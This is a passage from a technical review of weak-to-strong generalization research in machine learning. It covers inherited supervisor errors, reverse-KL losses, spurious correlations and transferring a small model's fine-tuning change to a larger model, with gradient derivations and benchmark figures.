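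Adding the labeller's logits would probably help little with any of this. When the two models disagree only slightly, an equal log-linear mix reduces the gradient towards a soft weak label to about a quarter of its usual size. Under plain gradient descent, this would preserve more of the strong model's prior knowledge, but so would a lower learning rate. Adam would largely cancel the reduction.

### Which weak errors the strong model inherits

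Equally accurate supervisors can produce students of very different quality. Burns and colleagues showed this by training a simple classifier on a language model's internal features with artificial weak labels. When the labels came from a classifier that used a subset of the same features, the student could reproduce that classifier's mistakes and hardly improved on it. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, at the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels because it could not predict the errors.

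"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tests the extreme case by adding the weak model's label to every prompt, so that the strong model can copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain weak labels, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is a reason for caution about the analogy to humans supervising stronger models. Larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisor's errors in the main experiments, but a system trained on large amounts of human writing might find human errors easy to predict.

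Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the point exact for linear students and squared error. In the simplest case, the student learns the closest function to the weak labels that it is able to represent. Split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student inherits the first part in full and discards the second. Its total error is

A + inherited error,

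where A is the error that would remain even with correct labels. The student beats its supervisor exactly when the discarded error is larger than A. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, yet the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

The trainer may be unable to see this difference without some correct labels. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and student, but different correct labels, which the trainer doesn't know. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other.

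Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that plain weak-to-strong training often left the strong model worse than its supervisors when the data distribution changed. Their method, RAVEN, learns a weight for each of several weak models while it trains the strong one. It outperformed the alternatives by over 30% on such data, and gave more accurate weak models higher weights. Li and Cai's result is compatible with this, but it means that accuracy could be a poor guide to weighting with other supervisors or another student.

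### Reversing the divergence

Training on soft weak labels minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p_w to p_s, which researchers call forward KL. Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, swapped the two distributions. Reverse KL is

Σ p_s(k)·log(p_s(k) / p_w(k)).

Both versions are lowest at p_s = p_w, so any advantage must come from the path of training or from limits on what the strong model can fit. The gradients show how the paths differ. With two answers, let p be the strong model's probability for the first and w the weak model's, with margins m_s and m_w. The gradient on the first answer's logit is p − w for forward KL and

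p(1−p)·(m_s − m_w)

for reverse KL. The factor p(1−p) is small when the strong model is confident. If it gives an answer 99% and the weak model gives it 40%, the gradient is 0.59 under forward KL but only 0.05 under reverse KL. If the strong model is undecided and the weak model gives an answer 95%, the gradient has a size of 0.45 under forward KL and 0.74 under reverse KL. Reverse KL thus leaves the strong model's firm opinions mostly alone and follows a confident supervisor where the strong model has none.

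Yao and colleagues report that reversing the loss improved the strong model in most of their settings. They also tried reverse cross-entropy, which drops the term for the strong model's own entropy. In experiments with GPT-2 models on a dataset about harmless answers, adding a confidence loss with a weight of 0.2 improved results slightly, and with this addition reverse cross-entropy consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. The formula for reverse KL suggests that reversing the loss could amplify errors when the weak labels are very noisy, because a confidently wrong weak model pulls an undecided strong model harder than it would under the ordinary loss.

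### Spurious correlations

Debiasing methods direct the strong model towards examples on which a shortcut fails. This can be a mistake when the labels come from a weak model. Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied image datasets in which the background usually matches the label, as when most cows appear in pastures and most camels in deserts. They used pretrained image models as teachers and students and trained only the final classification layers.

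The student's improvement over the teacher depends on the share of exceptions, such as cows in deserts, in both the teacher's labelled data and the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student. When the teacher had trained on the original data, with at most 5% exceptions, and the unlabelled data had the same share, the student outperformed the teacher on average in all four datasets. Balancing the unlabelled data reduced the improvement. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, adding exceptions to the student's data helped. Liu and colleagues derive a similar pattern for linear regression, where the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two shares.

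A likely reason is that a biased teacher makes most of its mistakes on the exceptions, so adding exceptions to the student's data also adds wrong labels. In debiasing, the same examples are valuable because their labels are correct. The result is indirect evidence for the conclusion about fusing the labeller's logits, since both methods emphasize examples that the weak model was likely to mislabel.

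Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident. They replaced cross-entropy with a loss that multiplies the gradient by p_s(y)^q, where p_s(y) is the student's probability for the weak label y and q is a constant between 0 and 1. At q = 0.5, a label with a student probability of 1% gets a tenth of its usual gradient. Linear mixing also reduces the gradient on labels to which the strong model assigns low probability, which can be useful when those labels are wrong but is unhelpful otherwise.

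Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. When the teacher was biased and the unlabelled data were balanced, the examples the student was confident about contained fewer exceptions than the full set. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from removing examples that a debiasing method would emphasise.

### Transferring only what the weak model learned

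A small model's predictions combine what it learned in fine-tuning with all the limitations it had before. Subtracting its logits before fine-tuning from its logits afterwards isolates the change. Adding this change to a large model's logits gives

z_large + α·(z_small, tuned − z_small, base),

where α sets the strength. Any error that the small model made equally before and after fine-tuning cancels.

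Earlier versions of this method used the same α throughout. In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) choose a new α for each token. They assume that fine-tuning would move the large model's prediction about as far as it moved the small one's, and they measure the distance by KL divergence in both directions. They then pick the α, usually between 0 and 2, that best matches these distances. Because the method doesn't train the large model, the large model and both versions of the small one must run for every token.

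They tested the method with a Llama 2 model of 13 billion parameters (13B) on five benchmarks, including school mathematics, factual questions and summarisation:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 13B before fine-tuning | 29.93 |
| Fine-tuned 7B models | 44.13 |
| 13B plus the 7B change, fixed α | 44.43 |
| 13B plus the 7B change, α set at each step | 46.09 |
| 13B after full fine-tuning | 47.79 |

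Fan and colleagues state that their method closes 96.4% of the performance gap, but 96.4% is the ratio of 46.09 to 47.79, not a share of a gap. The method closes about 90% of the gap to full fine-tuning if the gap is measured from the 13B model before fine-tuning. If it is measured from the 7B models, as in PGR, the method closes about 54% and a fixed α closes 8%. The large model does improve on what its small partner can do, but by much less than 96.4% suggests.

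Using a much smaller model can also do harm. Fine-tuned models of 1.1B parameters raised the 13B model's score on school mathematics from 6.9 to 18.3, above the small model's own 12.5, but lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 46.1 to 37.1. On TruthfulQA, the small model's change in logits was evidently a poor substitute for the change the large model needed.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, train the change into the strong model, so that it can run alone. They start with a weak model before and after alignment, which here means training it to give answers that people prefer. For each answer y in the training data, they minimise the squared difference between

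γ·log(p_s(y) / p_s, old(y)) and log(p_w, aligned(y) / p_w, old(y)),

divided by the answer's length. Here the probabilities are those of whole answers, and "old" refers to each model before alignment. A perfect match would give

p_s ∝ p_s, old · (p_w, aligned / p_w, old)^(1/γ),

which has the same form as adding the logit change with α = 1/γ. In one experiment on dialogue, they used γ = 0.1, which asks for ten times the weak model's change. The strong model can't match this for every possible answer, because its probabilities still have to sum to one.

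On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, this raised the win rate of a 7B model from 39.7% to 49.6%. The weak model had 1.5B parameters and a win rate of only 2.4% before alignment. Imitating its answers would presumably have made the strong model much worse, so the useful information must have been in how alignment changed the weak model. In a simpler test that rewarded summaries of a certain length, the two models' summaries had different distributions of lengths, which is further evidence that the strong model did more than copy. Zhu et al. and Fan et al. used different tasks and models, so their results don't show whether training the change into the strong model works better than adding it at decoding time.

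The same idea suggests combining fusion with weak labels by having the tuned small model write soft labels while the trainer fuses in the untuned small model's logits. The labels would then contain information that the untuned model lacks. By the formula for a frozen weak model, the strong model's optimum in a product of experts would be p_tuned/p_base, which is the change that tuning made to the small model. At λ = 0.5 the optimum would be p_tuned²/p_base, the tuned model's prediction with that change added a second time. Neither optimum includes the strong model's own prior knowledge, so even here that knowledge would survive only if training stopped early.
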